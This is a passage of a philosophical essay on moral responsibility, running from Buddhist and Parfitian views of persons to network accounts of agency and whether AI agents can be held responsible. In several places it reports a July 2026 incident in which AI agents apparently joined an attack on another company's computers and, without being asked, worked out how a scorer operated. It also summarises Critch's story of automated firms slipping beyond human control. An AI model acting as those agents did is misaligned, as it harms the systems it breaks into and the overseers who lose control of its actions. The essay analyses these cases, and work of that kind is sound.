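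The difference from Siderits is partly about whether the fiction of persons does more good than harm. The fiction makes people save for old age, but according to the Buddhist diagnosis it also makes them cling to what is theirs and fear losing it. In the arson case, a society without the fiction could still have a rule about who rebuilds burnt houses, but it would need another way to say that the arsonists owe the family a house.

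For four or five centuries, a substantial number of Buddhists, known as the Pudgalavādins or Personalists, held that a person is as real as the events that make it up. Like other Buddhists, they rejected the self. They thought a person depends on bodily and mental events but is neither identical to them nor separate from them, much as a fire depends on its fuel without being the fuel.

The Personalists thought Vasubandhu's account of responsibility was circular. He held that people group events into persons because it is useful to track how actions lead to consequences. But, Carpenter explains, momentary events taken separately are only rearrangements of parts. There is a murder only when someone groups an intention, a movement and a death together as the work of one killer. So the usefulness of tracking murders can't be the reason for grouping events into persons, because without that grouping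 there are no murders to track. Coseru quotes a Personalist warning that if there were no persons, there could be no killing and no theft. He adds that if living beings were mere conventional designations, killing an ox would be no different from breaking a clay one.

Vasubandhu can partly reply that people don't decide which intention moves which hand, or that an ox feels pain and a clay ox does not. They decide only which of these connections to name. But the more he relies on connections that hold whatever people decide, the closer he comes to the Personalists, who say that certain events belong together regardless of anyone's interests. The Personalists, however, have to treat this belonging as basic and unexplained.

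Someone who thinks that her link with the person who was cruel yesterday is a matter of convenience may not feel that she has to answer for the cruelty. The Personalists thought that people need a sense of responsibility strong enough to make them behave well, but without the sense of "mine" that makes them grasp. Whether people can have one without the other is a psychological question, and it's easy to imagine someone becoming possessive about her own virtue.

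Coseru defends the Personalists by appealing to consciousness. He argues that pain is always someone's pain because every experience is given to someone. This may be right, but it doesn't show that the subject persists over time, as responsibility requires. The subject of a pain could exist only as long as the pain does, in which case it would no longer exist by the time of a trial.

### Parfit on desert

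The English philosopher Derek Parfit reached a similar view of persons through different arguments, and remarked that the "Buddha would have agreed". In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he argues that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. He denies that any further fact, such as the existence of a soul, makes someone the same person from one year to the next.

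He describes two relations between these events. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. It comes in degrees and usually weakens over time. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of fifty may have few direct links with herself at ten, but each day of her life is strongly linked to the next, so she is continuous with the child she was.

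To show that identity is not what matters, Parfit imagines a surgeon who transplants the two halves of his brain into two bodies like his own. Each patient wakes up with Parfit's memories and character. The two patients can't both be him, and it would be arbitrary to pick one. Yet he would have survived if only one half had been transplanted, so it is hard to believe that he dies because both transplants succeed. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connection, which he has to both patients. If he had burned down a house before the operation, a judge would have no basis for picking one patient as the culprit, but on this view could hold both responsible.

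Parfit considers the claim that, if there is no further fact, nobody deserves punishment for anything they did. He thinks both this claim and its denial are defensible. He is more sympathetic to the moderate claim that a criminal deserves less punishment as his connections with the person who committed the crime weaken, and may deserve none if they are very weak. In his example, a man of ninety who rightly holds the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve to be punished. He compares the later self to an accomplice, who deserves more or less punishment depending on how involved he was in the crime.

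This fits the common feeling that it would be harsh to send the old man to prison. But it also makes memory count against people, since remembering is one of the connections. Suppose that forty years later two of the arsonists have reformed, but one has made himself remember the fire every day, out of remorse, while the other has comfortably forgotten it. The first has more connections with the crime, but it would be perverse if he deserved more punishment for that reason. Parfit could avoid this by giving more weight to character and aims than to memory, but he would need a reason beyond wanting the right answer.

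The mango story also supports the opposite conclusion. The owner's claim doesn't fade as one generation of fruit replaces another, because it rests on the unbroken line between them. Karma likewise affects people in later lives, when they usually don't remember what they did. So the Buddha of the traditional texts would probably have disagreed with Parfit about desert. If desert follows continuity, the Nobel laureate still deserves whatever he originally deserved. Reductionism alone doesn't settle which relation carries desert, and a reductionist can still think that none does.

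The last possibility becomes more pressing if one asks why anything matters on a reductionist view. Mark Johnston objected that if only the underlying facts can matter, and those facts concern particles, then nothing matters. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* replies on behalf of Siderits's Buddhism that pain is itself an ultimate fact and is bad. This is a good answer for pain, but it does little for desert, because a momentary event doesn't seem to be something that could deserve anything.

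### One body and one life to lead

Christine Korsgaard's reply to Parfit, *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), starts from the need to act and does not defend a soul or any other further fact. A woman may want both to stay and to leave, but she has only one body, so she has to choose. While deciding, she thinks of herself as something over and above her desires that chooses between them, whatever is going on in her brain.

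A similar need unifies her over time. Most of what people do makes sense only as part of something longer, such as a friendship or a career, and someone who takes up one of these has to think of whoever will carry it on as herself. According to Korsgaard, someone is one person because she has one life to lead, and not the other way around, as people usually suppose.

Sharing one body does not seem enough by itself to make a single person. A ship's crew also shares one vessel and must agree on a course, but its members remain many people. Korsgaard can reply that each sailor has other things to do and can leave at the next port, whereas nobody can leave her own body to pursue a different plan. She can also accept that a crew becomes something like a single agent while it has to act as one.

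Her argument works well for an arsonist before the fire. If he buys petrol on Monday to use on Friday, he is assuming he will be the same person on Friday. It works less well after the fire, when he still has to decide what to do next but could regard his past as inherited from a stranger. Perhaps he can't do so consistently. If he collects his week's wages on Saturday, he is claiming to be the person who worked for them, and that person bought the petrol. This reasoning would apply to most people. It might not apply to a monk who has given up wages and plans, though even he has to decide what to do.

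A Buddhist can accept nearly everything Korsgaard says about deliberation. On Siderits's account, the belief in lasting persons is a useful convention because it makes present events in a stream "identify" with later ones. The dispute is about whether the belief is only useful. Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts must already take the standpoint of a single agent, so no one could first weigh up whether to adopt it.

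Coseru's *Freedom from responsibility* makes a similar argument in the Kantian tradition. Someone who asks "What should I do?" must assume that she is free to do it, whether or not theory can show that she is. Coseru acknowledges that having to think of ourselves in a certain way may not make us that way. Korsgaard's reply is best taken as giving someone who agrees with Parfit about what exists a reason to go on treating people as agents. It doesn't show that Parfit is wrong, and it would take more argument to show that the agents deserve anything.

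### Whether anyone is left to address

Another objection draws on Darwall's second-personal reasons, which rest on the authority of whoever makes a demand. A consistent reductionist thinks that ultimately nobody makes or receives demands, so it seems that she can't sincerely direct her intentions towards persons and therefore can't act on reasons of this kind. If belonging to the moral community requires being able to act on them, she doesn't belong. She could rebuild the second family's house because homelessness is painful, but not because the family was entitled to ask her to.

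*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* responds by accepting most of this objection. It grants that rights and special duties to friends presuppose persons, and concludes that the only reasons left are impersonal reasons to reduce suffering and promote well-being. Keeping promises and respecting rights may still be best, because this generally makes life less painful. But we would then not be keeping a promise because we owe it to someone, which is what the critic objected to.

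A reductionist who follows Siderits can say instead that second-personal reasons are conventionally real. People sincerely repay debts even though they know that money is a convention, so perhaps they can sincerely make and answer demands even though they know that persons are conventions too. The comparison helps, but real people benefit from the convention of money, while on this view there is ultimately nobody to benefit from the convention of persons. Siderits speaks of "ironic engagement", in which someone who has recognized that the self is not ultimately real continues to live as if it were. Lea McGarrity, cited in *Ethics without Justice*, worries that nobody can take a self seriously if they think of it only as a strategy.

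The Personalists don't have this problem, since on their view there is a real person to make the demand and another to receive it.

The objection is most serious for the *bodhisattva*, who has vowed to free all beings from suffering. Coseru argues that an advanced bodhisattva can no longer feel resentment or gratitude, having understood that there are no beings of the kind those attitudes assume. Śāntideva asks whom the bodhisattva's compassion is then for, and answers that the illusion of effort lasts as long as the delusion that there is a task to be done. Coseru thinks this answer gives up agency altogether, even for the Buddha, who then could not have taught anyone. Śāntideva might reply that teaching works through its effects, as medicine does. But unlike patients, who can recover without understanding their medicine, the Buddha's pupils asked him questions and expected answers they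 could understand.

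## AI as the product of networks and political processes

Buddhist reductionists analyze a person into bodily and mental events. Several writers on technology and politics instead explain what happened by the larger arrangement of people and things that the person or machine is part of. They reach quite different conclusions about where responsibility lies.

### The gunman and the gun

The French sociologist Bruno Latour starts from the American gun control debate, in which one side's slogan is that guns kill people and the National Rifle Association replies that people do. He caricatures both positions in *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his book *Pandora's Hope* based on his article *On Technical Mediation* (1994). In his caricature, the first side thinks that a gun can turn a decent citizen into a killer, while the second thinks that people are already decent or criminal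 and that a gun only makes the killing quicker. Latour rejects the assumption they share, that either the person or the gun is merely an intermediary for the other.

Latour imagines an angry man who wants revenge but isn't strong enough to take it, so he picks up a gun. He may then do what he had planned, using the gun only as a tool, or he may end up doing what the gun was made for, whatever his plan was. More often, Latour thinks, a new goal appears. The man wanted only to injure someone, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. The gun changes too, from a sporting gun in a drawer to a weapon pointed at somebody. For Latour, the actor is now the combination of man and gun.

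He calls anything that contributes to an action in this way, human or not, an *actant*, and he attributes actions to whole associations of actants. For example, he says that the US Air Force, with its airports, launch pads and crews, is what flies, not a B-52. He likewise concludes that neither people nor guns kill, and that the actants must share responsibility for the action.

The gun's share of the responsibility can only be causal, like the faulty compass's share in a shipwreck. Latour also allows us to call one actor the prime mover, as long as we don't assume that this explains the whole action. A court could therefore convict the gunman without contradicting Latour. His account does raise a question about other people's responsibility, because if the gun helped to produce the intention to kill, whoever sold it contributed to that intention as well as to the wound. But that depends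 on how often guns change what people want, and Latour's only support here is an appeal to experience. He asks who has never wanted to stab something while holding a knife, and many readers will say they never have.

Designers try to change people's goals. FutureLearn's summary of Latour's ideas includes his example of the speed bump, which replaces a driver's aim of not endangering people with the aim of protecting the car's suspension. Insisting that only humans act doesn't always make it easier to hold them to account. *A Feel for Things* describes the history of the bump stock, an attachment that helps a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The US firearms agency had classed an early version as a machine-gun part and ordered its inventor to surrender his supply. A redesigned version went on sale unregulated because its manufacturer argued that the technology had no agency of its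 own. It drew public attention only after the mass shooting in Las Vegas.

### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power failure in the United States and Canada left about 50 million people without electricity. The political theorist Jane Bennett made it her main example in *Vibrant Matter* (2010). Several generators in Ohio and Michigan disconnected from the grid, at first for unrelated reasons, which changed the flow of power along the transmission lines. A brush fire burnt one line, others touched trees, and the remaining lines overloaded one after another. At one point twenty generators along Lake Erie shut down within a minute.

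Part of the cause was a shortage of *reactive power*. Current and voltage on a grid rise and fall like waves. When they do so in step, they deliver the active power that lamps use. Motors in refrigerators and air conditioners also need reactive power, in which the waves are out of step, and the whole system needs it to keep up its voltage. A 1992 law separated the production of electricity from its distribution, so companies began trading power over long distances. Heavily loaded lines use up more reactive power, which is hard to transmit over long distances. Power plants could have produced more of it, but they would then have had less active power to sell, and under the new rules the transmission companies couldn't compel them.

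Bennett calls the grid an *assemblage*, a term she takes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. An assemblage is an ad hoc grouping of very different things that work together, with some friction, under no central control. Some members matter more than others, but the group has powers beyond the sum of its members' powers. She counts coal, sweat, computer programs, legislation, profit motives and wood among the grid's members. She uses "agency" to mean roughly the power to make something happen, so both electricity and the assemblage as a whole have some. Even a brush fire has agency in this sense, though it doesn't meet List and Pettit's definition of an agent.

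Bennett concludes that the blackout was less the work of a doer than "a doing and an effecting", and that blame "will not quite stick" to it. She recognizes that this conclusion suits FirstEnergy, an Ohio company whose plant was involved early on and which wanted investigators to take account of large unplanned flows of power. She remarks that its directors were all too eager to conclude that nobody was to blame. But she finds it hard to assign them the most punitive kind of responsibility, since she thinks individuals can't bear full responsibility for their effects. She would enjoy calling deregulation and corporate greed the real culprits, but the most she can honestly affirm is that corporations are one of the places where people can apply efforts at reform.

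The responsibility she leaves to individuals is mostly forward-looking. People should ask whether the assemblages they belong to are likely to do harm, and leave or try to steer those that are. In the interview *Agency, Nature and Emergent Properties* (2013), she adds that they should experiment with changing such arrangements to reduce the suffering. She compares this to riding a bicycle on gravel, where the rider can shift her weight but doesn't fully control where the bicycle goes.

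Bennett also wants to keep some moral outrage, such as her own at the torture of prisoners in Iraq. This is hard to reconcile with what she says about FirstEnergy. If strong individual responsibility is "empirically false", as she thinks, it is false of interrogators as well as energy executives, because interrogators also work among orders, laws and equipment. She could say that her outrage is at policies, but officials chose those policies. She ends by presenting a political choice. People can acknowledge distributed agency and resist a politics of blame, or they can understate the agency of things in the hope of making particular humans more accountable. The second option makes sense only if holding someone accountable involves singling that person out.

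Critics soon questioned the usefulness of such an analysis. Ivakhiv (2010), in *vibrant food & energy matters*, liked the idea of distributed agency but thought that the chapter illustrated Bennett's thesis without advancing it. Cubitt (2010) called it naive to discuss the blackout without the deregulated energy market. That isn't quite fair, given how much Bennett says about the 1992 law, but Cubitt adds a useful comparison with California, where the energy company Enron had used campaign funds to press legislators for deregulation. The state had one serious rolling blackout before deregulation and 38 between the change in December 2000 and the return of regulation in June 2001. If blackouts start and stop with a rule while the trees and wires stay the same, the rule is a more plausible culprit than most things on Bennett's list. The figures don't prove this about Ohio, because they concern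 another state and another failure. But such comparisons could help rank the members of an assemblage by importance, which Bennett's account permits but doesn't attempt.

### Dai on two kinds of agency

The computer scientist Jessica Dai widens the view much less in *Beyond Personhood* (2024), where she still counts humans as agents and excludes only the machine. She was responding to research that treats language models as if they were people making moral decisions. In one set of tests, researchers ask a model whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent a deadly explosion. Another study placed the moral development of OpenAI's GPT-4 in the range of a graduate student's.

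Dai thinks such work assumes a *mechanistic* view of agency, on which an agent is anything that can take in information and act suitably on it. She finds this view in List and Pettit, and links it to Plato's idea that virtue is knowledge of the good. On this view, people act badly only because they lack information, so improving an AI system means giving it more data. The ideal system would simulate a perfectly ethical person. Dai objects that no such person exists. If the system still did harm, anyone could say only that it had simulated the ethics incorrectly.

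She accepts that language models may be agents in the mechanistic sense but argues that they fail List and Pettit's further conditions for responsibility. The main one they fail, in her view, is control, since a model that writes "A is better than B" hasn't done A. This point is less persuasive now than it was in April 2024, because the agents of July 2026 did much more than write sentences.

Her other view of agency, the *volitional* one, comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor distinguishes weak evaluation, which is judging options by their results, from strong evaluation, which is judging them by the kind of person one would be in choosing them. For example, someone who wants to be courageous might refuse to do something cowardly even if it would benefit her. Taylor thinks animals evaluate only weakly and that strong evaluation defines human agency. Dai gives the example of a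 good driver, who needs skill and knowledge of the rules but must also keep choosing to drive well.

According to Dai, AI systems don't choose in this way. Producing an answer doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model doesn't become anything by choosing. She considers a possible exception in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model is corrected against a written list of principles. Asking which version of the model would better fit the list may be a rough kind of strong evaluation, but she thinks the model would still lack what Taylor calls *original purpose*.

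Taylor gives the example of a computer that is calculating a payroll only because somebody uses it for that. If someone else ran the same program tomorrow to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Its purpose is *derivative* because it depends on the user. People and animals have purposes of their own because things matter to them. Dai stresses that having such purposes has nothing to do with ability, so a far more capable computer could still have only derivative ones. In her view, the principles in Constitutional AI don't give a system its own purposes, because humans wrote them.

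This last step seems to confuse whether a purpose came from someone else with whether it exists only relative to a user. Children get most of their principles from adults, but nobody concludes that a grown woman's honesty is really her mother's. Taylor's payroll example concerns the second test, dependence on a user. The July agents are hard to classify by that test, because many of them set out to learn how a scorer worked when no user or designer had wanted them to. It doesn't follow that anything mattered to them, which Taylor also requires. Training may have produced behaviour that has a goal but serves nobody's purpose, which doesn't clearly fit either of his two categories.

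Dai concedes that no experiment can verify or rule out strong evaluation or original purpose. This is hard to reconcile with her unqualified claim that AI has no intrinsic desires, but it supports a more modest argument that may be all she needs. If we can't tell whether a system has purposes of its own, we shouldn't delay accountability until we know.

### AI as the outcome of a political process

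Dai proposes that we judge AI as the outcome of political processes. She uses "political" to mean that people's goals conflict and that each person's goals deserve respect. She suggests two standards, correctness and legitimacy.

Correctness is easiest to judge in a particular use. When a doctor commits malpractice, we may think he is a bad person, but we hold him accountable by the standards of medical work. Similarly, Dai cites researchers who compared language models with human therapists by the known standards of good therapy. Whether a model meets those standards is a much clearer question than whether it is a good person, although a general-purpose chatbot has no single job to judge it by.

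Legitimacy concerns the procedure by which a decision is made, so a voter may dislike an election's result but accept it because she agreed to majority rule. Developers often shape a language model by asking many people which of two answers they prefer and training the model on the results. Dai points out that this turns individual preferences into general rules, though a person may like an answer without wanting it to become a rule for everyone. She draws on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, for whom a collective decision is legitimate only if each individual also wills it as a member of the whole. People would therefore have to do far more than supply data; they would have to take part continuously and commit themselves to the outcome. She adds a condition from the philosopher David Estlund, that the procedure be likely to reach correct decisions. She admits that existing attempts at participation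 mostly fall well short of Rousseau's standard.

Responsibility on this view rests with people, but it isn't always clear which people. Dai mentions asylum cases that failed after machine translation replaced human translators, and asks which decisions made this possible and who took them. Judging the procedure won't fully answer that, because a fair procedure can produce a bad rule and a careless official can misapply a good one. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) goes further by requiring organisations to assign all responsibility for decisions involving AI to human moral agents. It describes AI systems as the "muscles, sinews and ligaments" of a bureaucracy, which make the organisation more powerful but take over none of its members' responsibility.

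### Seeing structures and asking for reasons

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff also objects to describing AI systems as autonomous agents, and prefers to see them as assemblages of technology, business interests, data and users' labour. But in his *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025) he says this is an ethical stance and not an alternative ontology. He favours it because it opens up criticism, whether or not it is truer. If someone believes that an AI system acts autonomously, he thinks it is pointless to tell them they are mistaken and better to ask where the belief came from and who profits from it.

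He doesn't quite keep to this, since he remarks in a parenthesis that treating AI as human-like is also metaphysically wrong. And asking who profits from a claim can't replace asking whether it is true. OpenAI said after the July intrusion that AI agents can act dangerously without human direction. A company under investigation might find that claim convenient, but it could still be true.

Mühlhoff, though, uses the assemblage view for a different purpose than Bennett does. He wants people to see structures without blaming victims or absolving perpetrators, even when each perpetrator's contribution looks marginal. He wants to use regulation to align the companies that build and use AI systems, and isn't interested in whether the systems themselves share human values. He also defends what he calls *critical anthropocentrism*, the view that ethical argument is pointless unless it reaches someone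 who can care and take responsibility. He thinks it can reach humans but not a chatbot. His network therefore includes people who can be addressed, and he places responsibility with companies and with citizens acting together.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2019), the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh starts from the people affected by AI. He assumes that only humans can be responsible agents and considers two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: control over what one does and knowledge of it. AI makes both harder to meet, because outcomes depend on many people ("many hands") and also on "many things", which affect one another and the people using them. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* applies this idea to financial crises, which arise from interactions between the parts of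 a system, although most ethical codes still assign all responsibility to individual designers and users.

Coeckelbergh treats responsibility as a relation to another person, the *patient*, who may demand reasons. When a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application, the clerk who tells her may have followed the rules without knowing why she was refused. If he owes her an explanation, the bank has to give him a system whose decisions he can explain. On this view, a duty to understand the technology follows from what its users owe to others. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes the relational account in similar terms, and adds that it still seems strange to demand answers from even the most sophisticated AI. In Coeckelbergh's network, therefore, humans both give and receive the answers. His account implies that the woman deserves an answer, but deciding whether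 the clerk, the manager or the software firm owes it to her takes a further argument about their jobs.

### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, worries instead that people may guard against every dangerous agent and still lose control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. They take turns at the front, and whoever is there tends to choose the route. The process is *robust* because it survives interference with one member, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't much matter who plays which part. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by changing his alone.

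In the story Critch uses as his main example, companies adopt software that does their managers' work, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, until humans can no longer control them and eventually can't survive. In a second version, software replaces the engineers first, and in a third, the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed. Competitive pressure leads to the same outcome in all three.

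If humanity were destroyed, one could attribute it to many agents acting together or to competitive pressure. Critch thinks these accounts are compatible, as chemistry and biology are, but that the first suggests giving each agent better preferences, while the second suggests reducing the pressure. He deliberately avoids calling the competitive process an agent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly holds that a market coordinates but doesn't act. It does count AI systems as actors, without claiming that they are moral agents.

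One reader praised Critch's post for showing that the danger "is not about agency", while another thought that the biggest dangers are about agency and that the post distracts from them. The first reader also thought that Critch's stories assume too much efficiency, since big companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may object. The stories illustrate a possible pattern but don't show how likely it is.

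A process that doesn't depend on any particular agent still depends on agents, just as the walkers get to the restaurant because they all want dinner. People may still be tempted to use the idea to excuse themselves. For example, a manager who automates her department can say that a competitor would have done it anyway. This could be true and still be a poor excuse, as it would be for a getaway driver to say that the gang had other drivers. Critch doesn't discuss blame, but his account fits a forward-looking duty better than it fits blame, and that duty would fall mainly on those who can change the rules for everyone at once.

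### Whether spreading agency lets everyone off

An account that spreads agency over a whole network may seem to leave people who are harmed with nobody to complain to. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises this worry about autonomous AI agents, which may have no operator and may have been made by a loose collective of programmers. Responsibility could then become so diffuse "as to lose its bite". The paper recommends finding ways to hold the AI itself accountable, or an associated party such as its owner. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questions whether a chain of responsibility among many AI agents must end anywhere in particular, but suggests that investigators could still trace a fault if they had a detailed enough record of what each agent had promised to do.

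Defenders of the wider view reply that people who look for a single culprit often find the wrong one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on people who work with swarms of robots in emergencies, uses M. C. Elish's phrase *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, the person nearest a machine may take the blame for failures of a much larger arrangement. If an operator supervising fifty drones misses a warning from one, firing her may satisfy everyone but leave in place the decision to give one person fifty drones.

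This is a good reply, but it doesn't support the idea that nobody is responsible. The operator's treatment is unfair largely because someone else decided how many drones she would watch, and could have decided otherwise. That is a reason to look further for the people who should answer. Dai, Mühlhoff and Coeckelbergh can all accept this. It is more awkward for Bennett, because her list puts members of Congress alongside a brush fire, and questions about what they knew, what they could have done and what their job required make sense only for the members of Congress.

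The shortage of reactive power is a harder case because each company may have acted sensibly under the rules it faced, and Bennett says the advocates of those rules didn't foresee the result. It might be wrong to blame any of them very much for the August 2003 blackout. But once investigators had explained the shortage, regulators and legislators could foresee another, and they would be responsible for it if they left the rules unchanged.

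## Whether AI systems can be responsible agents

Most writers who treat agency as distributed across a network still expect people or organizations, such as clerks, companies or regulators, to answer for what AI does. If an AI system could answer for its own actions, their accounts would omit a responsible party.

List and Pettit's 2011 book on group agency gives three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a *normatively significant choice*, in which it could do something right or wrong. It must have *judgmental capacity*, the understanding and evidence it needs to judge its options as right or wrong. It must also have *relevant control* over which option it takes. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), List treats a close variant of these conditions as necessary and sufficient.

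### A tool-using agent under the three conditions

The AI agents of July 2026 are a good test case. For now, we can treat the running copy of the model, with its tools, as the agent, though which part of such a system would be the agent is a further question.

Breaking into another company's computers is normally wrong, so any agent that chose whether to join the attack faced a normatively significant choice. Whether the agents chose is less certain. Some joined and some refused, but small differences in what each had read could explain this. The same might be true of people, though, and we don't usually require more evidence before saying that each person made a choice.

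Judgmental capacity requires evidence and understanding. At least some of the agents had enough evidence, since one noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised. Understanding is harder to establish. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* objects that a model of agency built only from beliefs and desires leaves out reflection on whether one has a reason to act on a desire. List and Pettit add a capacity for practical reasoning to supply this. The agent that paused because the work lay outside its task may have been reflecting in this way, or it may only have imitated reflection. Much of the dispute about AI responsibility concerns how to tell the two apart.

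Dai's 2024 doubt about control concerned models that mostly wrote text. The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026) contrasts early chatbots, which only reacted to prompts, with agents built on later models. When someone asks for a cinema ticket, such an agent can look up films and reviews, consider what the person has liked before, and pay, without needing anyone to approve its choice of film. It controls which option it takes at least as much as an assistant who buys tickets for an employer.

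The agent has less control over its goals. Chai and Railton say that people still set most of these, leaving the agent to form plans and sub-goals. But sub-goals can matter a great deal. In July, nobody had assigned the sub-goal of learning how the scorer worked.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something can be an agent without having a mind. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) restate Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. An agent must be *interactive*, meaning it perceives its surroundings and responds to them; *autonomous*, meaning it can act without constant direction; and *adaptable*, meaning experience changes how it behaves.

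Floridi and Sanders apply these criteria at a chosen *level of abstraction*, a choice about what to observe. A spam filter looks adaptable to someone who sees only that it blocks more of the right messages each week, but a programmer who reads the code may find one fixed rule and a growing file of examples. Agency therefore depends on the observer's level of description. This possible weakness isn't specific to machines, because a physicist could also describe a person at a level where nothing adapts. The method doesn't settle which level matters for blame.

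Floridi and Sanders call a suitable system a moral agent only in the weak sense that it can be a source of good or evil actions. They don't extend blame to machines because, they say, artificial agents "lack a psychological component" (quoted in Courtenage, 2023, *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*).

Formosa and colleagues deny that present AI has even basic agency. A bacterium keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, they say, whereas AI systems stay within objectives that people programmed and can't learn from what happens to them as they run. This description fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the agents of July, which pursued an objective nobody had programmed. Chai and Railton also report methods that let agents keep adapting after their initial training. Formosa and colleagues could still say that the bacterium, unlike the AI agent, has something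 at stake in what it does. That may be right, but List and Pettit's definition doesn't require an agent to have anything at stake.

Chai and Railton prefer to answer in terms of degree rather than yes or no. They list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent: representing its surroundings and options, having goals, estimating what each option is worth, choosing between them, planning and monitoring itself over time, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has several of these capacities to a small degree. The July agents, which kept up a joint effort for days, had much more of them.

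Chai and Railton place self-regulation in light of norms outside the seven, in a further group of more sophisticated capacities that includes self-reflection and an understanding of other minds. A system could therefore do very well on all seven and still be completely indifferent to right and wrong.

### The comparison with companies

People already blame companies, which suggests that a responsible agent needn't be a human being. List argues that some organised groups really are agents, on the grounds that social scientists can't explain what they do without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. He says that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain it, we are provisionally justified in believing that it has the property. We believe in gravity on similar grounds. The July agents' false belief about the scorer has a similar role in explaining what they did.

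In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy, but nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List thinks that a company can be to blame in its own right if it is organised so that it can make moral judgments and act on them, and he sees no conceptual reason why a sophisticated future robot couldn't do the same. But he warns against concluding that a company or a machine is to blame just because people want a culprit. Sometimes there is less blame to assign for a terrible accident than people feel there should be.

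Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible because they are conversable agents, and conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. Giving reasons in conversation matters less if they don't affect what happens afterwards, so a chatbot may not qualify more easily than a corporation, even though it replies to any challenge at once. When a ferry company promises to improve its safety checks, its staff can change the procedure and passengers can complain if they don't, but a chatbot that promises to do better may keep no record of the promise.

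Courtenage sets out the parallel with companies in detail and then rejects it. A company can have a policy that defines bribery as a harm, and engineers can give a machine a representation of harm to use when it compares its options. So far, machines seem to meet the conditions for responsibility in the way companies do. His objection concerns control. Suppose someone secretly plants beliefs and desires in a man's mind so that he wants to hurt his neighbour. The man does what he wants, but he isn't to blame, because the want is not really his own. Courtenage thinks that designing a machine is like manipulating this man. Adding randomness doesn't help, since the designers chose that too, and a machine that rewrites its own code does so by standards that came from its original design. The objection doesn't apply to companies, because their human members can change a company's aims for reasons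 of their own.

Hakli and Mäkelä reach a similar conclusion about robots in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, arguing that products of engineering can't have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

The comparison with manipulation works well for a face-recognition system whose makers specify what it should look for, but less well for a model whose makers find out afterwards what the training has produced. Unlike a manipulator, OpenAI did not get the behaviour it wanted. Courtenage could reply that the machine's goals still came from outside, whether or not anyone intended them. But a person's first goals also come from outside, so that reasoning would excuse everyone.

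Courtenage sees this difficulty and allows that a sufficiently "weak" design might leave room for responsibility. His example is a robot whose only goal is the general one of making people happy by being happy itself, and which must learn from people how to do this. He doesn't say how weak the design must be. General-purpose agents already seem closer to this robot than to the face-recognition system, so his argument may exempt fewer machines from responsibility than he suggests.

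### Consciousness and sanctions

Many philosophers think it makes no sense to blame something without conscious experience. On the standard view, which Formosa and colleagues take from Kenneth Himma, a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and know what morality requires, and both abilities require consciousness. Carissa Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies" because she thinks they lack sentience and therefore moral understanding. A system that has never felt pain can learn that people avoid it, but perhaps it can't grasp why causing pain is bad.

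Courtenage replies that consciousness is not enough for responsibility, since young children have it, and that it isn't necessary either, since people blame companies. The first point is true but doesn't answer Véliz, who claims only that sentience is necessary. The second is better, but Stephanie Collins thinks that a company can be responsible only if it has human members who can be aware, on its behalf, that it will do wrong. Since every company includes conscious people, blaming companies can't show that consciousness is unnecessary.

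The case for requiring consciousness depends on why consciousness matters to responsibility. If it matters because it lets someone understand harm, a system that understood harm without being conscious would be a counterexample, though such a system would be hard to recognise. If it matters because blame and punishment are supposed to hurt, the objection concerns sanctions rather than agency.

Robert Sparrow argues that a machine can't be responsible because it can't suffer punishment. Courtenage again points to companies, which we punish although they feel nothing. But a fine takes money that the company is trying to keep, and its managers may behave differently to avoid another. To have a similar effect on an AI agent, a sanction would have to set back a lasting goal, and the agent would have to connect the setback with what it had done. The coordinators in July had stopped running before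 OpenAI knew its models were involved. Developers can retrain the underlying model, which may prevent a repeat, but this is closer to what Strawson called treatment than to punishment. An agent that ran for years, with a memory and a budget, would have more to lose. So the force of Sparrow's objection depends partly on how people build and use these systems.

### Norms and optimisation

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no such improvements would help, because language models can't respond to norms at all. The argument concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for training a model on which answers people prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences as a single score, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers score highly. The argument runs roughly as follows:

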